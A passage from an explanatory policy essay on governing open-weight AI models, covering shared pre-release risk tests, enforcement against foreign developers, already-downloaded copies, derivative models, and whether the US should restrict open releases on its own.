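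Common tests would replace a system in which each company sets its own limit. Özcan and colleagues point out that in July 2025 DeepSeek's updated R1 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Anthropic had warned that Opus 4 might pose a high weapons risk, while DeepSeek had published R1's weights with few restrictions. General benchmarks don't measure that risk, so the comparison can't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but a common test could have shown whether it was. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the biology trials of 2025 and 2026 show how uncertain test results can be.

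### Foreign developers, old copies and derivatives

A national testing law has limited force against a laboratory abroad. The EU can fine a company that does business in Europe, but has little power over one with no staff or assets there. A developer can also try to avoid a law by excluding a region. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not give people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Such an exclusion may keep a company out of legal trouble, but it can't stop someone in Europe from obtaining the model files.

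Governments can pressure the sites that distribute weights, and the largest, Hugging Face, is American. But a developer could still post the same weights on a Chinese site. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it serves both sides. China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The two countries could use the dialogue to discuss common tests, but it falls well short of an agreement to block each other's unsafe releases.

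Release rules cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded. A government could ban their use, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that a ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. Rules for hosting companies would work better for very large models, because few people can run K3 at home and cloud providers are easy to find. They would work poorly for small models and against criminals willing to use stolen or foreign computers. Because downloaded copies are so hard to control, tests before release should leave a margin for later improvements in fine-tuning.

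Open models have too many derivatives to test one by one. In 2026, for example, users were adding about 200 versions of Qwen each day. A better approach is to test the original model after deliberately tampering with it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to count the risk from cheap modifications as part of the original model's risk. Governments could then require anyone who makes a large change, such as training a model extensively on hacking, to test the new version.

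Deciding what counts as a derivative is also difficult. The Senate's defence bill would cover models made by fine-tuning, distilling, quantising or merging the named Chinese models. Under a strict reading, an American Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers could be barred from military use, although its original weights came from Meta. Officials might never find out about the training unless the developer disclosed it. The rule makes some sense for government purchasing, where an agency can demand records from its suppliers, but it would be very hard to apply to everything on the internet.

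### If one country restricts open models alone

Opponents of American restrictions argue that users would switch to foreign models. An article in Just Security says that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a leading model or depend entirely on closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would build on Chinese models, and China would gain influence without slowing down.

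This is a strong argument against restricting ordinary American models, since Chinese models already lead in downloads and many are just as easy to obtain. It is weaker when an American developer has a model that is more dangerous than any open one. Withholding that model would delay access to its abilities until a foreign developer caught up, which would give defenders more time. The delay would reduce influence only slightly if the developer kept publishing its safer models.

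Some supporters of openness would go further and encourage American releases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. This could attract developers who fear lawsuits, but unless it required testing, it would also reduce their incentive to look for dangers before publishing.

The strongest open models now come mostly from China, so the Chinese government's decisions may affect their supply more than the US government's. If Chinese officials stopped granting automatic licences, users everywhere, including American companies, would lose access to new versions even if no US law prevented their use.
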